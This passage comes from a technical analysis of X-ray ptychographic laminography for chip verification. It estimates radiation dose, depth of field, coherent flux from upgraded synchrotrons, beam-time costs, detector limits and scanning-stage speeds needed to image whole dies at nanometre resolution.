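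For the 20-nanometre scan at 10 kiloelectronvolts, the copper would absorb about 70 million gray if the beam entered from the circuit side and about 12 million if it came through 240 micrometres of silicon first. The thickness of the silicon hardly affects the second dose, because thicker silicon requires more photons but absorbs the extra ones before they reach the copper.

Du and colleagues base their limit of a billion gray on experiments in which battery particles changed size at about that dose and the crystal structure of thin silicon layers began to deteriorate. Dose also scales with the inverse fourth power of resolution, so the scan would reach a billion gray at a resolution of about 10 nanometres from the circuit side and about 7 nanometres through the silicon. At 4 nanometres it would deliver between 8 and 45 billion gray.

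Copper absorbs several times less X-ray energy below 8.98 kiloelectronvolts than just above it, and its phase contrast is also better there. By the same formulas, a bare circuit imaged at 4 nanometres with 6.2-kiloelectronvolt X-rays would receive roughly 600 million gray, which is under the limit. But these X-rays are practical only if the silicon is first thinned to a few tens of micrometres. The inspector therefore has to choose between grinding away more of the chip and giving it a higher dose.

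The limit of a billion gray is approximate, and chips may tolerate more or less radiation than battery particles. Holler's group reports that a flat chip is much more stable under the beam than an isolated pillar, and that software can correct small deformations. Howells and colleagues suggest finding the real limit by lengthening the exposure until the resolution stops improving in line with the scaling law. Damage probably begins at that point. An inspector could run this test on a spare chip of the same design before scanning the others.

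Radiation damages working circuits at far lower doses than it damages wires. It leaves trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers, and many commercial chips malfunction after a few hundred gray. Manufacturers typically rate chips for use in space to between 1,000 and 10,000 gray. Even with the beam coming through the wafer, a 20-nanometre scan would deliver about 2 million gray to the silicon around the transistors, and a 50-nanometre scan about 50,000. It is doubtful that chips would still work in electrical tests after these doses, although Deng's group expected them to. Heating a chip can remove some of the trapped charge, though probably not all the damage. The scan could therefore make a verification chip unusable even if the chip passes inspection.

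### Depth of field

Sharper images also have a shallower depth of field, or depth of focus, beyond which tomography can no longer treat a view as a simple shadow. The limit exists because waves spread out as they travel, so a small detail at the top of the circuit and an identical one at the bottom produce different patterns. Du and colleagues give it as

depth of field ≈ 5.4 × resolution² ÷ wavelength.

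At 10 kiloelectronvolts, this depth is 17 micrometres at a resolution of 20 nanometres, 4.3 at 10 nanometres and 0.7 at 4 nanometres. The tilted beam's path through the circuit is about 10 micrometres, which fits within the depth at 20 nanometres but is about 15 times too long at 4. For the 12-nanometre limit of the 2019 Swiss scans, the formula gives a depth of about 4 micrometres at the wavelength the group used, close to the depth of the circuit they imaged.

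Plain silicon below the circuit does little harm to the image because it contains no detail to go out of focus, but its surface can cause problems. Deng's team saw fringes about 210 nanometres apart superimposed on the wiring in their first image. This is close to the spacing of about 193 nanometres that theory predicts for features 300 micrometres away, on the far side of the wafer.

Unlike radiation damage, a shallow depth of field is mainly a software problem. In the multislice method, the program divides the chip into slices no thicker than the depth of field. It calculates how the wave changes in each slice and spreads on its way to the next, then corrects the slices over repeated rounds, as in ordinary ptychography.

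Multislice reconstruction also reduces the number of views the scan needs, because each view contains some information about depth. For an object 10 micrometres across at a resolution of 4 nanometres, the Crowther criterion requires about 7,900 views. With multislice reconstruction, Du's formula gives about 550 at 10 kiloelectronvolts. The total number of photons stays the same, so each view needs more of them, but the stage turns fewer times.

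The Swiss group's tenfold extension of the depth of field uses a different method, called filtered back-propagation, which comes from tomography with visible light. The talk *Extended depth-of-field X-ray tomography at 4 nm resolution* (2024) describes it. The method corrects for the spreading of the waves when the software combines the views, so the software doesn't have to divide the chip into slices. At 10 kiloelectronvolts and 4 nanometres, a tenfold extension would give a depth of field of about 7 micrometres. That is enough for the pillars less than 5 micrometres across that the group has imaged at this resolution, but not quite enough for the 10-micrometre path through a tilted die.

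## How much usable X-ray light upgraded synchrotrons deliver

A 20-nanometre scan of the large reference die needs about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ photons. The scan time depends on how many coherent photons a beamline can put on the chip each second. Physicists expected new storage rings to raise that number by a factor of 40 to 100, and rebuilt beamlines to raise it by a factor of up to 10,000. Several of the new rings are now running, but one of the first ptychography experiments at a new ring recorded about as many photons per second as a scan at an old ring did in 2017.

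### Why only part of the light is coherent

The brightness of an X-ray source is the number of photons it emits per second, per unit of area and per unit of solid angle, within a band of wavelengths 0.1% wide. Waves from a small patch of the source stay in step only within a narrow cone, and the wider the patch, the narrower the cone. The width of the patch times the angle of the cone is about one wavelength, both horizontally and vertically. This is why Du and colleagues multiply by the wavelength twice:

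coherent flux = brightness × wavelength².

Lenses cannot get around this limit, because focusing the beam into a smaller spot spreads the rays over a wider angle, and the product of spot size and angle stays the same. To get a coherent beam from a source that is too large, a beamline has to block most of the light with slits.

The old Swiss Light Source had to discard nearly all of its X-ray light because so little of it was coherent. Bunk (2008) calculated that cSAXS, the beamline where Holler's group works, received about a trillion photons per second at 12.4 kiloelectronvolts, of which 5 billion, or 0.5%, were coherent. Holler's group wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that the coherent share was a few percent. The figures are compatible because the share grows with the square of the wavelength, so it would be about 2% at 6.2 kiloelectronvolts, where the wavelength is twice as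 long.

Most of the loss was horizontal. By Bunk's figures, the source was 200 micrometres wide and 20 high, and its light spread over 135 microradians horizontally and 25 vertically. Size times spread was therefore 54 times larger horizontally than vertically. The new rings reduce the horizontal value.

X-ray free-electron lasers have a higher average brightness than any synchrotron ring, but they are a poor choice for scanning a chip. Du and colleagues explain that the lasers' pulses last tens of femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), which is too short for heat to escape, so a single pulse can vaporise part of the sample. Ptychography needs the sample to stay intact because it has to return to the same spot at hundreds of angles.

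### How more magnets narrow the electron beam

The emittance is the size of the electron beam times the spread of its directions. An electron loses a random amount of energy each time it emits an X-ray photon in a bending magnet. It then bends more sharply than its neighbours and starts to swing from side to side as it circles the ring. A long bend separates electrons of different energies widely, so each loss starts a large swing.

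A multi-bend lattice splits the same bend among more magnets, with focusing magnets between them that keep the electrons close together. For a given type of lattice, the emittance grows with the cube of the angle by which each magnet bends the beam and with the square of the electron energy. *The concept for hard X-ray beamline optics at SLS 2.0* (2024) describes the Swiss upgrade, which replaced groups of three bending magnets with groups of seven and raised the energy from 2.4 to 2.7 gigaelectronvolts. Together, those two changes should reduce the emittance about tenfold. The planned reduction was about 37-fold, and stronger focusing and magnets that bend the beam slightly backwards account for the rest.

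Measurements at two other rings confirm that the method works. *Measurements of ultralow emittance and transverse coherence at the Advanced Photon Source* (Wootton, 2025) reports an emittance below 50 picometre-radians at the upgraded Argonne ring, down from about 3,000 before the upgrade. The High Energy Photon Source (HEPS) near Beijing reached 57 picometre-radians at a beam current of 100 milliamps, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *HEPS Achieve a Historical Milestone* (2025). Its design values are 34.2 picometre-radians and 200 milliamps (Zhang, 2026), so it had not yet reached its full brightness.

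A perfectly coherent X-ray beam of 10 kiloelectronvolts has an emittance of about 10 picometre-radians. Even the best of these electron beams has a horizontal emittance several times larger than that, so the slits still have to remove much of the light.

### The rings in late 2026

At least six fourth-generation rings now produce X-rays energetic enough to image chips. The table lists the gain each project promised separately from the coherent flux its users have measured at a ptychography beamline.

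| Ring | Status | Promised gain | Coherent flux measured at the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX IV, Sweden | operating since 2016 | new ring, no earlier one to compare | not stated |
| ESRF-EBS, France | operating since 2020 | about 100 times the brightness | not stated |
| Sirius, Brazil | operating | new ring | not stated |
| APS-U, United States | operating since 2024 | over 100 times the coherent photons | not stated |
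| SLS 2.0, Switzerland | ring operating, cSAXS in commissioning in mid-2026 | about 40 times the coherent flux | to be determined |
| HEPS, China | trial operation since December 2025 | new ring, highest design brightness | at most 370 million photons per second |
| HALF, China | under construction | over 100 times, for soft X-rays | none yet |
| SPring-8-II, Japan | planned | about 100 times the brightness | none yet |

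The upgraded Advanced Photon Source sent its first X-rays to a beamline on 17 June 2024 (Salles 2024, *Upgraded advanced photon source sees first X-ray light for science*), and the project is now formally complete (Photonics Online 2026). Vogt's *The Upgraded APS* puts the gain in brightness at up to 500 times, while *The Velociprobe* had predicted over 100 times more coherent photons. Both figures can be right because the gain varies with photon energy, but neither measures how many photons reach a sample.

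In mid-2026, the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland said that it had postponed installing the mirrors at its cSAXS beamline and was still commissioning the beamline. It listed both the total and the coherent flux as "t.b.d." Several of the sharpest and largest three-dimensional ptychographic scans of chips had come from this beamline, so the most direct test of the group's forecasts has yet to happen.

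HEPS started trial operation on 3 December 2025. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *高能同步辐射光源计划年内正式运行* a plan for it to pass national acceptance and begin formal operation in 2026. IHEP, which built the ring, calls it the fifth fourth-generation synchrotron in the world and the first in Asia in *HEPS in the media*. China and the United States therefore each have a ring that could be used to inspect chips.

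According to a 2026 talk for the HEPS team, China had three synchrotrons under construction, including HEPS, and three in planning. But not every new ring would be useful for imaging whole chips. The Hefei Advanced Light Facility (HALF) will specialise in soft X-rays, which penetrate far too little silicon to reach the circuits of an intact chip. It sent an electron beam through its linear accelerator in September 2026 but had yet to commission its storage ring, according to China Daily's *China's new-generation synchrotron radiation facility achieves first beam* (2026). Japan's SPring-8-II would be useful because it is designed to run at 6 gigaelectronvolts, the same electron energy as HEPS and the Argonne ring.

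### From the source to the chip

A ring's brightness describes the light at its source. Before that light reaches the chip, a monochromator selects a narrow band of wavelengths, slits remove the incoherent part, and lenses or mirrors focus the rest.

Dong and colleagues give the peak brightness of HEPS as up to 4 × 10²¹ in the usual units. At 12.4 kiloelectronvolts, the energy of their experiment, the formula gives about 40 trillion coherent photons per second in a 0.1% band. They used a silicon crystal cut to pass a band of only about 0.003%, which leaves roughly 1.2 trillion per second. Their detector recorded 370 million photons per one-second exposure, about 3,000 times fewer than that.

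The peak figure is a maximum, and the ring may not have reached it at this energy or at the beam current it was running. The slits probably also account for much of the difference. Dong's team notes that closing the slits to improve coherence often reduces the flux by several orders of magnitude. Even after this filtering, only about 70% of the light was in the main coherent mode, and the software had to model three weaker modes as well. The team chose the narrow crystal for its stability, since their aim was sharpness, and they think more flux is possible. Their result is therefore a poor measure of the most that HEPS can deliver, but it shows that design brightness doesn't reliably predict how much light a working experiment uses.

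The optics lose light too. Du estimates that only a tenth may get through, assuming two pairs of mirrors, one to carry the beam to the microscope and one to focus it. The multilayer mirrors for the Swiss upgrade lose less light. Tests on a neighbouring beamline measured reflectivities of 74 to 82%, so a pair would pass roughly 55 to 68% if those figures are for one reflection.

A brighter source also heats the optics, which can distort or shake the beam. The new Swiss undulators, the rows of magnets that produce the X-rays, emit up to 8.9 kilowatts instead of 5. Because the useful beam is narrower, absorbers can stop most of this power early, and less than 100 watts should enter the beamline, compared with 300 to 400 before. But the power is about three times as dense at the centre of the beam. The designers therefore cool the silicon monochromator with liquid nitrogen to around the temperature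 at which silicon stops expanding when heated, and run the pump slowly to limit vibration.

Vibration matters because an unsteady beam kept the Swiss group's resolution near 15 nanometres for years. Dong and colleagues report that nitrogen-cooled monochromators can still make the beam drift by tens of nanometres, several times the size of the smallest detail they resolved. They had to correct for this drift in software.

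### What a wider band costs

Most of the loss at the monochromator is deliberate. The usual silicon crystal passes a band only about 0.013% wide. A multilayer that passes the undulator's whole 1% band would let through up to 77 times as much light.

The cost is a blurred diffraction pattern, and the blur is greatest at the edge of the detector, where the finest detail is. It stays smaller than a speckle if

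bandwidth ≤ 2 × resolution ÷ width of the beam on the chip.

With a beam 10 micrometres wide and a resolution of 20 nanometres, the bandwidth limit is 0.4%. A 1% band would need a beam no wider than 4 micrometres at that resolution, or 0.8 micrometres at 4 nanometres. A narrower beam therefore allows a wider band, but halving its width quadruples the number of positions to scan. The software can exceed the limit by modelling several wavelengths at once, but this takes more computing and makes the finest detail more sensitive to noise.

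A zone plate focuses each wavelength at a different distance. The zone plates at cSAXS have focal lengths of 35 to 70 millimetres, so a 1% change in wavelength moves the focus by 0.35 to 0.7 millimetres. Mirrors focus all wavelengths at the same point, so they are better suited to use with a multilayer.

These limits probably explain why the Swiss estimates differ. *The concept for hard X-ray beamline optics at SLS 2.0* projects an almost hundredfold gain from the multilayer. In *cSAXS at SLS2*, Menzel (2018) counted a factor of 10 and described the result as "(sufficiently) coherent flux". Holler's group also used 10. The larger figure is the gain in light that passes the monochromator, while the smaller one is a more cautious estimate of the gain that ptychography can use.

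### How much of the 10,000-fold gain exists

In the 10,000-fold forecast, Holler's group attributed a factor of 100 to the storage ring, well above the planned 40. The difference may come from a new undulator. In his slides, Menzel expected a factor of about 32 from the ring and 3 from the undulator, which multiply to about 100. In the 2024 design, the expected combined gain in brightness is 60 to 300, depending on photon energy, and the expected total gain for the beamline, including the multilayer, is 1,000 to 10,000.

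| Component | Factor | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and undulator | 100 | emittance measured at Argonne and HEPS, no coherent flux yet from cSAXS |
| Wider bandwidth | 10 | mirror coatings tested at a neighbouring Swiss beamline, not yet shown in a chip scan at cSAXS |
| Better focusing | 10 | sharp images with mirrors at HEPS, mirrors at cSAXS postponed |

The ring upgrade is the best-supported part of the forecast 10,000-fold gain. Argonne has reduced its ring's emittance at least 60-fold, and coherent flux should rise roughly in proportion if the rest of the beam stays the same. The bandwidth and focusing factors rest on separate demonstrations. In mid-2026 PSI still listed a bandwidth below 0.02% for cSAXS, which matches a crystal rather than a multilayer. The evidence from the rings therefore makes a 40- to 100-fold gain credible, but the remaining factor of 100 or more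 is still a plan. No published flux measurement has confirmed any of the gain at the beamline for which Holler's group made the forecast.

The next table shows how much each step would help. It starts from Bunk's 5 billion coherent photons per second and assumes that the old zone plate delivered a tenth of them to the chip, as the factor of 10 for better focusing implies. That gives 500 million per second, close to the 400 million in Deng's experiment at the old Argonne ring. The times cover only delivering the photons, and they assume copper wiring and a beam that hits the chip face-on.

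| Beam | Photons per second at the chip | Large die at 20 nm | Small die at 50 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Swiss beamline | 5 × 10⁸ | 13 years | 5 days |
| With the new ring (40 times) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 months | 3 hours |
| With the new undulator too (100 times) | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 weeks | 72 minutes |
| With a wider band (1,000 times) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 days | 7 minutes |
| With better focusing (10,000 times) | 5 × 10¹² | 12 hours | 43 seconds |

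Even the old beam had enough light to scan the small die in five days, and that die's scan time depends much more on the detector and the stage than on the light. The large die needs at least the upgraded ring and the wider band to bring its photon time down to days. At 4 nanometres, the large die would take about ten months even with the full gain.

### The first images from upgraded rings

Published images do not yet show ptychography becoming much faster. At HEPS, Dong and colleagues recorded 961 patterns of a flat gold test pattern in about half an hour, covering 11 by 11 micrometres. At their resolution of 7.8 nanometres, that is about 1,000 resolution elements per second. The Velociprobe reached 90,000 per second for flat images at the old Argonne ring. At the HEPS pace, one flat view of a square centimetre would take about 50 years, including nearly half in dead time.

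The one-minute laminography scan at the upgraded Argonne ring was much faster, but it is little evidence of how much coherent flux the ring delivers. Nikitin and colleagues used a rotating diffuser to make the beam less coherent, because their lens-based microscope works better with less coherent light. The upgrade still helped them, because the smaller source let them shape the beam into a ring of light that fits the optics, so less of it hits the beam stop in the middle. They wrote in 2025 that three-dimensional ptychography still took tens of hours to days, and that they expected the upgraded rings to shorten this dramatically.

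Livingstone, Bosch and colleagues (2025) combined a new detector with continuous scanning to image brain tissue at the ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble (*Scaling up X-ray holographic nanotomography for neuronal tissue imaging*). Their abstract says this increased "data acquisition time" by more than a factor of two, but they almost certainly mean speed. The method is related to ptychography but uses fewer exposures. The improvement came from the equipment at the end of the beamline, which they say must improve before scientists can make full use of the brighter source.

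In another early result, PSI's *Sharper, smaller, brighter* reports improved focusing after the upgrade at PX III, a Swiss beamline for studying protein crystals. This confirms that the new electron beam improves the light at a working beamline, although PX III does not do ptychography.

*Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources* (2024), written by Argonne specialists as their new ring was coming into use, argues that the extra flux can speed up imaging by several orders of magnitude only if instruments and algorithms also improve. *Scanning through space and time* (2026), a review of a related kind of microscopy, also says that higher flux is not enough on its own, because detectors miscount photons that arrive too close together.

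The most relevant new microscope at Argonne, PtychoProbe, was only just opening to users. *The PtychoProbe at the new APS* (Preissner, 2025) describes it as the last of the upgrade's new beamlines to be commissioned, with optics designed to focus the beam to 5 nanometres. Such a small spot is good for bandwidth, but covering a die with it would take an enormous number of positions, so an inspector would probably use a wider, defocused beam.

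### Beam time, beamlines and cost

A large synchrotron typically runs for users about 5,000 hours a year, or 208 full days. The rest of the year goes to maintenance, upgrades and machine tests. A scan that needs a year of continuous exposure would therefore take about 21 months on one beamline, even if nobody else used it.

Many other researchers want time at HEPS, the Chinese ring. It had provided nearly 5,000 hours for 222 experiments by mid-February (Lu and Lu, *HEPS*, 2026). By the end of April the total was 7,632.5 hours for 295 projects (Beijing Youth Daily, *高能同步辐射光源年内投入运行*, 2026). This must be the sum over several beamlines, because only about 3,600 hours had passed since trial operation began. The average project got 26 hours. One team used five days to measure stress at more than 800 points on a high-speed train wheel. The first formal call for proposals drew 1,740 in 40 days, about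 six times the number of projects HEPS had supported until then.

Five days is also the photon time for the small reference die with the old Swiss beam, so one such scan could fit within a generous allocation if the equipment could run that fast. Scanning large dies routinely would need a dedicated beamline.

Few existing beamlines are suitable. Argonne planned for about ten ptychography beamlines after its upgrade, and smaller rings usually have one to three. Fourth-generation rings worldwide have roughly 20 to 40 in total. Most have stages for samples much smaller than a die. Only a handful are designed for laminography with ptychography, including the Swiss LamNI instrument and Argonne's LYNX beamline. Even cSAXS divides its time between ptychography and other techniques, such as small-angle scattering.

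A government that already has a ring could afford to build more of these beamlines. Each new one costs very roughly $15 million to $30 million, plus a few million dollars a year for staff and upkeep. A ring costs far more. The Argonne upgrade was an $815 million project, according to the source that Du and colleagues cite for it, and that was for a new ring in an existing building.

Suppose a dedicated beamline costs $20 million, lasts ten years and needs $3 million a year to run. That is $5 million a year, or $1,000 for each of its 5,000 hours, not counting a share of the ring's own running costs. At that rate, the large die's seven weeks of exposure with the new ring and undulator would cost about $1.2 million. With the full 10,000-fold gain, the exposure would take 12 hours and cost about $12,000.

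## How fast detectors and scanning stages can work

With the full 10,000-fold gain in flux, a beamline could deliver all the photons for a 20-nanometre scan of the large reference die in 12 hours. But the detector also has to record those photons as separate diffraction patterns, or frames, while the stage moves the chip from one beam position to the next. The number of frames is

frames = (area ÷ step²) × viewing angles,

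where the step is the distance between neighbouring beam positions. With steps of 1 micrometre, one square centimetre has 100 million positions. At 2,000 angles that makes 200 billion frames, which take about 230 days at 10,000 frames per second.

More light would not shorten the 230-day scan. The scan needs 2.1 × 10¹⁷ photons, or about a million per frame, so at 10,000 frames per second it can use about 10 billion photons per second. The full forecast gain would supply almost 500 times that. The extra photons could make the image cleaner, but they would also increase the dose.

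### Steps, beams and viewing angles

The step size depends on the width of the beam, because neighbouring spots have to overlap. In the Swiss flat image of 2014, the step was about a third of the beam's width. At that ratio, 1-micrometre steps need a beam 3 micrometres wide. Doubling the beam's width doubles the step and cuts the number of frames to a quarter, while halving the number of angles only halves the number of frames.

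The table gives frame times at 10,000 frames per second. The 125-angle column shows how much time ADePt, the neural network that works from few views, would save if it worked on a whole die.

| Step | Beam width | Large die, 2,000 angles | Large die, 125 angles | Small die, 2,000 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µm | 1.5 µm | 2.5 years | 58 days | 37 days |
| 1 µm | 3 µm | 230 days | 14 days | 9 days |
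| 2 µm | 6 µm | 58 days | 4 days | 56 hours |
| 4 µm | 12 µm | 14 days | 22 hours | 14 hours |

The number of angles that laminography needs follows from the depth of the circuit. Take one point at the top of the circuit layer and another directly below it at the bottom. A beam that crosses the layer at an angle θ to the rotation axis shifts the two points apart in the image. Measured along the die, the shift is the depth times tan θ. When the stage turns the chip, the direction of this shift turns with it. If the top point moves by more than one line and one gap relative to the bottom point between neighbouring views, the software can no longer tell reliably which layer a line belongs to. Dividing a full turn by the largest safe rotation gives

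views = π × depth × tan θ ÷ resolution.

At LamNI's angle of 61°, a circuit 5 micrometres deep needs about 570 views at 50-nanometre resolution, 1,400 at 20 nanometres and 7,100 at 4 nanometres. The number of views doesn't depend on the die's width, so a whole die needs no more than a small patch. Rotating the die like a pillar would take nearly 800,000 views at 20 nanometres by the Crowther criterion, even if the beam could get through it edge-on.

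Experimenters take more views than this minimum. The formula gives about 1,200 for the Swiss fine scan of 2019, and Holler's group took 2,872. Two thousand views is therefore a reasonable allowance for a 20-nanometre scan. A smaller θ would need fewer views, about 800 at 45°, but it would widen the cone of missing information. The tilt also helps a little, because at 61° the die presents only half its area to the beam, but the frame times here leave out that saving.

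### Frames per second and photons per pixel

A detector has a maximum frame rate and a maximum count rate, which is the number of photons each pixel can register per second before it starts to miss some. Most ptychography detectors are photon counters, in which each photon releases a pulse of charge in a pixel and the electronics count the pulses. When photons arrive too close together, their pulses merge and the pixel counts too few photons.

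*EIGER2 hybrid-photon-counting X-ray detectors for advanced synchrotron diffraction experiments* (Donath, Šišak Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used photon counter. Without correction, its reading peaks when about 7 million photons per second hit a silicon pixel, then falls as the beam gets brighter, so the same reading can correspond to two different intensities. A circuit that counts an unusually long pulse as several photons removes this ambiguity. The detector can then measure at least 3.8 million photons per pixel per second below 10 kiloelectronvolts, and more than 10 million above 12.4 kiloelectronvolts. Rigaku's *Performance Evaluation of the High Frame Rate Detector XSPA* gives a similar limit of about 9 million for a competing product.

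The limit matters because most of the beam passes straight through the chip and lands on a few pixels in the middle of the detector. In *High-resolution and high-sensitivity X-ray ptychographic coherent diffraction imaging*, Takahashi, Abe and colleagues (2023) put 26 billion photons per second on a test pattern, and the brightest pixel received about 250 million, or 1% of the total. With the light spread in the same way, a photon counter limited to 10 million photons per second in each pixel could handle a beam of only a billion photons per second, a tenth of what the 10,000-frame scan needs. Some experimenters put absorbers in the beam, which discards some of the light that the new rings were built to supply.

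Takahashi's detector, CITIUS, avoids the problem by measuring the total charge in each pixel instead of counting pulses. In *The CITIUS detector*, Hatsui (2024) reports a limit of 945 million photons per pixel per second at 10 kiloelectronvolts and a rate of 17,400 frames per second. CITIUS could therefore handle the 50 billion photons per second expected from the new Swiss ring and undulator. The full forecast of 5 trillion photons per second would be about 50 times its limit, unless the optics spread the central beam over many more pixels.

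| Detector | Status | Pixels | Frames per second | Photons per pixel per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIGER | in use | 500,000 | 3,000, or 9,000 for 30 seconds | 135,000 at 9,000 frames |
| EIGER2 | in use | 1 million | 2,250 to 4,500 | 3.8 million to over 10 million |
| XSPA | in use | 1 million | up to 56,000 | about 9 million |
| CITIUS | in use | 840,000 | 17,400 | 945 million |
| Large CITIUS | delivery planned for December 2025 | 5 million | 17,400 | about 1 billion |
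| Argonne and SLAC design | in development | 32,000 | 1 million | not stated |

Photon counters reach their highest frame rates by storing fewer bits per pixel or reading fewer pixels. At 9,000 frames per second, the EIGER stores four bits per pixel, so each pixel can count at most 15 photons per frame. The XSPA stores two bits per pixel at 56,000 frames per second, which limits the count to 3. The EIGER2 can reach 98,000 frames per second by reading only about two dozen rows of pixels, but such a narrow strip records fine detail in only one direction.

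CITIUS is already used for ptychography at more than one facility. *Broadband high-resolution X-ray ptychography system spanning tender to hard X-ray regimes* reports a resolution of 13.4 nanometres with it at NanoTerasu, a Japanese synchrotron. Its frame rate could possibly be raised somewhat, since Hatsui (2024), in *Development of 5.04 Mpixel CITIUS detector for high-resolution ptychography*, mentions a demonstration at 26,100 full frames per second.

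Everyday practice is much slower. *Data acquisition from high-rate detectors at MAX IV* (Bell, Cascella and colleagues, 2026) lists typical detector rates at the Swedish ring. At NanoMAX, its beamline for imaging with very small beams, the EIGER2 detectors run at no more than 100 frames per second, although the 1-megapixel model can reach thousands. The paper attributes such gaps partly to slow motors and other instruments that have to keep pace. At 100 frames per second, the 200 billion frames would take 63 years.

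### Compressing frames on the sensor chip

Pixel circuits can already run at a million frames per second, but the wiring cannot carry the data off the chip that fast. Rasheedi, Contini and colleagues (2025), in *A 28nm Multiply-Accumulate ASIC Architecture for On-Chip Data Compression*, calculate that a sensor of only 200 by 200 pixels would produce 480 gigabits per second at that rate. They estimate that such a chip could send out at most about 160 gigabits per second, and call that figure optimistic. The chip would therefore have to compress the data at least threefold before sending it.

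*A lightweight, user-configurable detector ASIC digital architecture with on-chip data compression* (Strempfer, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposes compressing the data on the detector chip without losing any of it. Most pixels in a diffraction pattern record few photons or none, so the chip can store each small block of pixels using only as many digits as the block's largest count requires. This shrank five real ptychography datasets by factors of 3.3 to 21, so all five meet the threefold minimum, though one does so only narrowly.

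The design also has an optional step that discards some information. A count of N photons is uncertain by about √N, so the chip can store the rounded square root instead of the count. Every count from 13 to 20 is then stored as 4 and read back as 16. In most of the five cases, this step improved compression by a further factor of about 1.5.

Rasheedi's group points out that when compression varies with the image, the sensor chip whose data shrink least sets the frame rate for all the chips in a large detector. Their own design always shrinks the data by the same factor, between 100 and 250. It represents each frame as a mixture of standard patterns computed from earlier measurements and sends out only the amount of each pattern. The logic fits into the 2-millimetre strip available at the edge of a sensor with 192 by 168 pixels.

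In a trojan search, this method carries the same risk as a neural network trained on ordinary circuits. An unusual structure may scatter light in a way that the standard patterns don't describe well, and the detector chip would discard the difference before anyone could examine it. Strempfer's lossless method is slower but safer, because it keeps all the data.

Both are designs, not finished detectors. *On-chip Bragg peak extraction from MHz frame rate X-ray detectors* (2026) adds some evidence that such logic can run fast enough. In simulations for the same 192 by 168 pixels, a circuit that picks out bright spots handled a million frames per second in 28-nanometre technology and about 535,000 in 130-nanometre technology. That circuit is for crystals, which produce isolated spots. It would be useless for a chip, because much of the detail is in the faint speckles between the bright areas.

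### Keeping the chip in motion

In step scanning, the stage stops for every frame, which can add hours to a long scan. The laminography scan with 2,000 angles has a published measuring time of 11.1 hours, which equals the exposure time alone (400,000 exposures of 0.1 seconds each). LamNI's settling time of up to 40 milliseconds per step could add about four hours.

An instrument can shorten the pauses by moving the beam as well as the chip. The stage that carries the chip is heavy and slow to settle, but the lens that shapes the beam is light, so the lens can make the quick, small movements while the stage makes the larger ones. Such an instrument achieved the 5-millisecond pause that Batey and colleagues give as the best for step scans. At that rate, the pauses alone for the 200 billion frames would still take 32 years.

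Fly scanning removes the pauses by keeping the chip or the lens moving continuously while the detector records. *The Velociprobe* reports that Argonne's microscope sweeps its lens across the chip and holds its position to within 2 nanometres. According to Jiang and colleagues, the detector, not the motion, limited the microscope to 3,000 frames per second.

Several groups have since gone faster:

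- *High-speed free-run ptychography at the Australian Synchrotron* reports moving the sample at 250 micrometres per second and covering 140 square micrometres per second. The detector ran freely, and software worked out afterwards where each frame belonged.
- Batey's team covered 273 square micrometres per second at 9,000 frames per second. Their equipment logged the position at most 3,000 times per second, so they interpolated the positions in between.
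- Argonne ran a prototype detector continuously at 20,000 frames per second while scanning at 4 millimetres per second, according to *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources*.
- Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron where Batey works, passed 100,000 frames per second by 2024, with flat views in under a second.

A high frame rate does not guarantee a sharp image. Batey's scan at 9,000 frames per second had a resolution of only 285 nanometres, partly because each frame contained few photons. The Australian team found that motion during the exposure, beam instability and positioning errors limited their resolution more than the number of photons did.

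Scanning the large die at 10,000 frames per second, with 1 micrometre between frames, requires a stage speed of 10 millimetres per second. That is 2.5 times the Argonne speed of 4 millimetres per second and 40 times the Australian one. The stage would cross the die in one second, 10,000 times for each view, and would travel 200 kilometres over 2,000 views. At the Argonne speed, the same path would take about 19 months, so the stage would be too slow for the detector.

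At this speed, a stage that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, a tenth of gravity, needs only 0.02 seconds to reverse at the end of each row. With a detector that records a million frames per second, the stage would have to move at 1 metre per second to keep the same step size. It would cross the die in a hundredth of a second but take two seconds to turn round, so most of the gain from the faster detector would be lost without wider steps or a very different stage.

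Precision is harder to keep at high speed too. At 10 millimetres per second, a timing error of one microsecond misplaces a frame by 10 nanometres. The chip also moves a micrometre during each frame, which smears the pattern. Software can treat a smeared pattern as a sum of several sharp ones, called modes. Batey's team estimates the number of modes as the distance travelled during the exposure divided by the resolution. Their scans needed at most six modes, while this one would need 50 at a resolution of 20 nanometres, and correspondingly more computing. Exposing for only a tenth of each frame would reduce the number of modes to five but waste nine-tenths of the light.

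The microscope in *The PtychoProbe Beamline* comes closest to these requirements. Its design precision would be ample for a 20-nanometre scan.

### Wider beams and several beams

A wider beam allows longer steps, but it produces finer speckles, and the detector needs more pixels to record them. If the pixels of the finished image are half as wide as the resolution, the rule is

detector pixels across ≥ 4 × beam width ÷ resolution.

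At a resolution of 20 nanometres, a beam 3 micrometres wide needs a detector 600 pixels across, and a beam 12 micrometres wide needs one 2,400 pixels across. Doubling the beam's width quarters the number of frames but quadruples the pixels in each, so the total number of pixel readings stays the same. The scanning speed a detector allows therefore depends on how many pixels it can read per second.

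A camera running at a million frames per second can still read relatively few pixels per second. *New opportunities for time-resolved imaging using diffraction-limited storage rings* describes a camera that records 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 16,000 frames per second but only 128 by 16 pixels at 1.1 million, so it reads about a seventh as many pixels per second at the higher frame rate. The million-frame design from Argonne and SLAC reads 32 billion pixels per second, and Hatsui (2024) gives 87.7 billion for the large CITIUS.

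With the widest beam each detector could use, and about 1,400 angles, recording the large die at 20 nanometres would take about 130 days with EIGER2, 18 days with the million-frame sensor, and about a week with the large CITIUS. Several of the million-frame sensors side by side would be faster still. But for CITIUS to finish in a week, the stage would have to move at about 65 millimetres per second, 16 times the speed demonstrated at Argonne.

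A wider beam also requires a narrower range of wavelengths. At 20-nanometre resolution, an 11-micrometre beam, about the widest that the large CITIUS could record, could use a band of only about 0.36%, which contains roughly a third of the light in the full 1% band. An ordinary silicon crystal already selects a much narrower band than that, so with one, widening the beam loses no more light.

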